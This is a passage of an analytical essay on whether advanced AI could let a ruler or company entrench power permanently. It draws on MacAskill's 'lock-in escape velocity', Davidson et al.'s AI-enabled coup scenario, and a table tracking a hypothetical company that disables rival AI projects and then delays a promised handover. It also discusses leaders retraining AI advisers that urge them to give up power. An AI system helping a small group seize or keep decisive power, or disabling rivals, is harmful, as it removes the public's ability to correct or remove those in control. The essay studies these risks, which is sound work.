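AI might make promises more believable. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes treaties that AI would enforce, provided each country could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey them. An amnesty enforced this way would be harder to break than the ones that failed in Argentina and Turkey. But it would require much better methods for inspecting AI, and although it would make leaving office less dangerous, a ruler who was safe in office would still have little reason to leave.

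### Rulers who don't die

A ruler's death has ended or softened several entrenched regimes. The Protectorate fell eight months after Cromwell died, Stalin's successors released prisoners and stopped the mass executions, and Nigeria's generals handed over power within a year of Sani Abacha's death. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could remove this limit by stopping people from ageing or by copying their minds. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A much longer life would also make power worth more to the person holding it.

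Fewer successions would mean fewer of the contests that favour ruthless people. Hayek's argument about promotion might also weaken, because AI can do the cruel work that people would otherwise do to get promoted. But if the only contest is for control of the company, nobody can correct a bad result later. MacAskill expects the people most likely to become global dictators to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or sadistic. Colleagues removed Robespierre and Khrushchev, but the leader of an AI-enabled coup could later replace even his closest allies with AI, as Davidson et al. point out.

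Decisive AI could turn entrenchment into *lock-in*, an arrangement of power or values that nobody can undo. No historical regime has come close to that. Revolutionary regimes have broken down at about 1 percent a year, and at that rate a regime has less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 500 years.

MacAskill argues that rulers could use AI to keep reducing their risk of losing power. If they were secure for 10 years, they could use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk shrinks fast enough. If the risk stayed at 10 percent at every stage, the rulers would almost certainly fall eventually. If it started at 10 percent and halved at each stage, they would have about an 81 percent chance of never falling.

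*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentrated power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it must explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. MacAskill's explanation is that loyal AI could prevent rebellion, a world government would have no foreign rivals, and better forecasting would leave fewer surprises. These are predictions about technology that nobody has built, and he accepts that even a global dictator might later choose to give up power. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson adds that a dominant power on Earth would still face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

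### Certainty with better advisers

Belief in an enormous danger carries over almost unchanged. A group that thinks it is protecting everyone alive, and perhaps all future generations, can justify nearly any sacrifice. MacAskill describes how staying in power can start to feel like a duty. Power helps people protect whatever they value, so they can always find a reason to keep it "for a little bit longer". Giving up power might even seem reckless if fascists could take over later.

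AI advisers might make leaders less certain. Stalin's subordinates had good reason to fear contradicting him, but an AI need not fear its owner. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests that AI with good moral character could push back on its users, as a virtuous human adviser would. A safety-minded group also has an unusual reason to be humble, since it worries that clever people can lose control of what they build.

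But the group would choose and train its own AI advisers. If an adviser kept saying that it was time to hand over power, the group might conclude, perhaps correctly, that the AI was faulty or trying to manipulate them. The group could then retrain the AI until its advice changed, or until it only repeated what the group already believed.

### What a few revolutions can predict

Cromwell's officers, the Jacobins and the Bolsheviks all came from largely agricultural countries that were at war or had recently been. Three cases are too few, and too unlike an AI company, to show how likely such a company would be to break its promise. The company might also lose its advantage. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists among the possible outcomes of building AGI that progress slows, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope.

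These are good reasons to distrust any precise forecast, but the comparison depends more on incentives than on how often revolutions fail. If those who hold power also judge when to give it up, and nobody else can make them leave, whether they leave depends on what they want. That would be true of a company as well as a party. The evidence that armies and colleagues can force leaders out also comes from hundreds of coups, which differ widely.

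The differences could increase the danger as well as reduce it. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar doubts that checks and balances that developed over centuries at human speed will carry over to AI. She thinks extreme concentration of power could happen without a coup. If so, people might have no clear moment to resist and no promise to hold anyone to.

### A company that promises to leave in two years

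Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that replaces its employees with AI and builds a huge robot workforce. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive uses swarms of tiny drones to seize the capital. A fairer test of good intentions would be a company whose AI disables every rival project without hurting anyone. Its leaders sincerely fear a catastrophe, and they promise to hand over their AI to a new international body in two years.

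| Time | What happens | What has restrained rulers in a similar position | Does it restrain the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | The company stops its rivals | Soldiers who refused orders, as in South Korea | Partly, because its own staff could refuse |
| Month 6 | After a leak, it replaces most of its staff with AI | Colleagues who turned on a leader, as in France in 1794 | Hardly, once the staff have gone |
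| Month 12 | No new rival has appeared, and the company credits its own monitoring | Dangers whose end everyone could see, as in Rome's wars | No, unless inspectors have comparable AI |
| Month 18 | The new body meets, and its members quarrel | A successor with the power to dismiss the ruler, as in France in 1946 | Hardly, because the body can't compel it |
| Month 24 | The company says it needs one more year | Fear of overthrow, as in Nigeria in 1979 | No |
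| Year 40 | The founders would normally be dying or retiring | Death, as in Nigeria in 1998 | Perhaps not |

A company could delay handing over control of a decisive AI for reasons it sincerely thought were excellent. Companies often tighten security after a leak, and they could reasonably worry that a successor would be divided by quarrels. San Martín handed Peru to a weak congress, which army officers soon forced to accept their choice of president. A company that knew this history might delay to avoid repeating it.

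The leaders might still keep their promise, though after two years nobody could force them to. The public date would make any delay obvious, and people who took power only to prevent a catastrophe could be relieved to give it up.

Other people would have more influence over the company at the beginning. As MacAskill notes, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are essential to chip production, and new factories take a long time to build. The company would also need electricity, customers and some human engineers. Two years later, its AI might be designing and making the chips itself. Governments and staff could therefore hold the company to its promise most easily in the first months, when they would have the least reason to doubt that promise.
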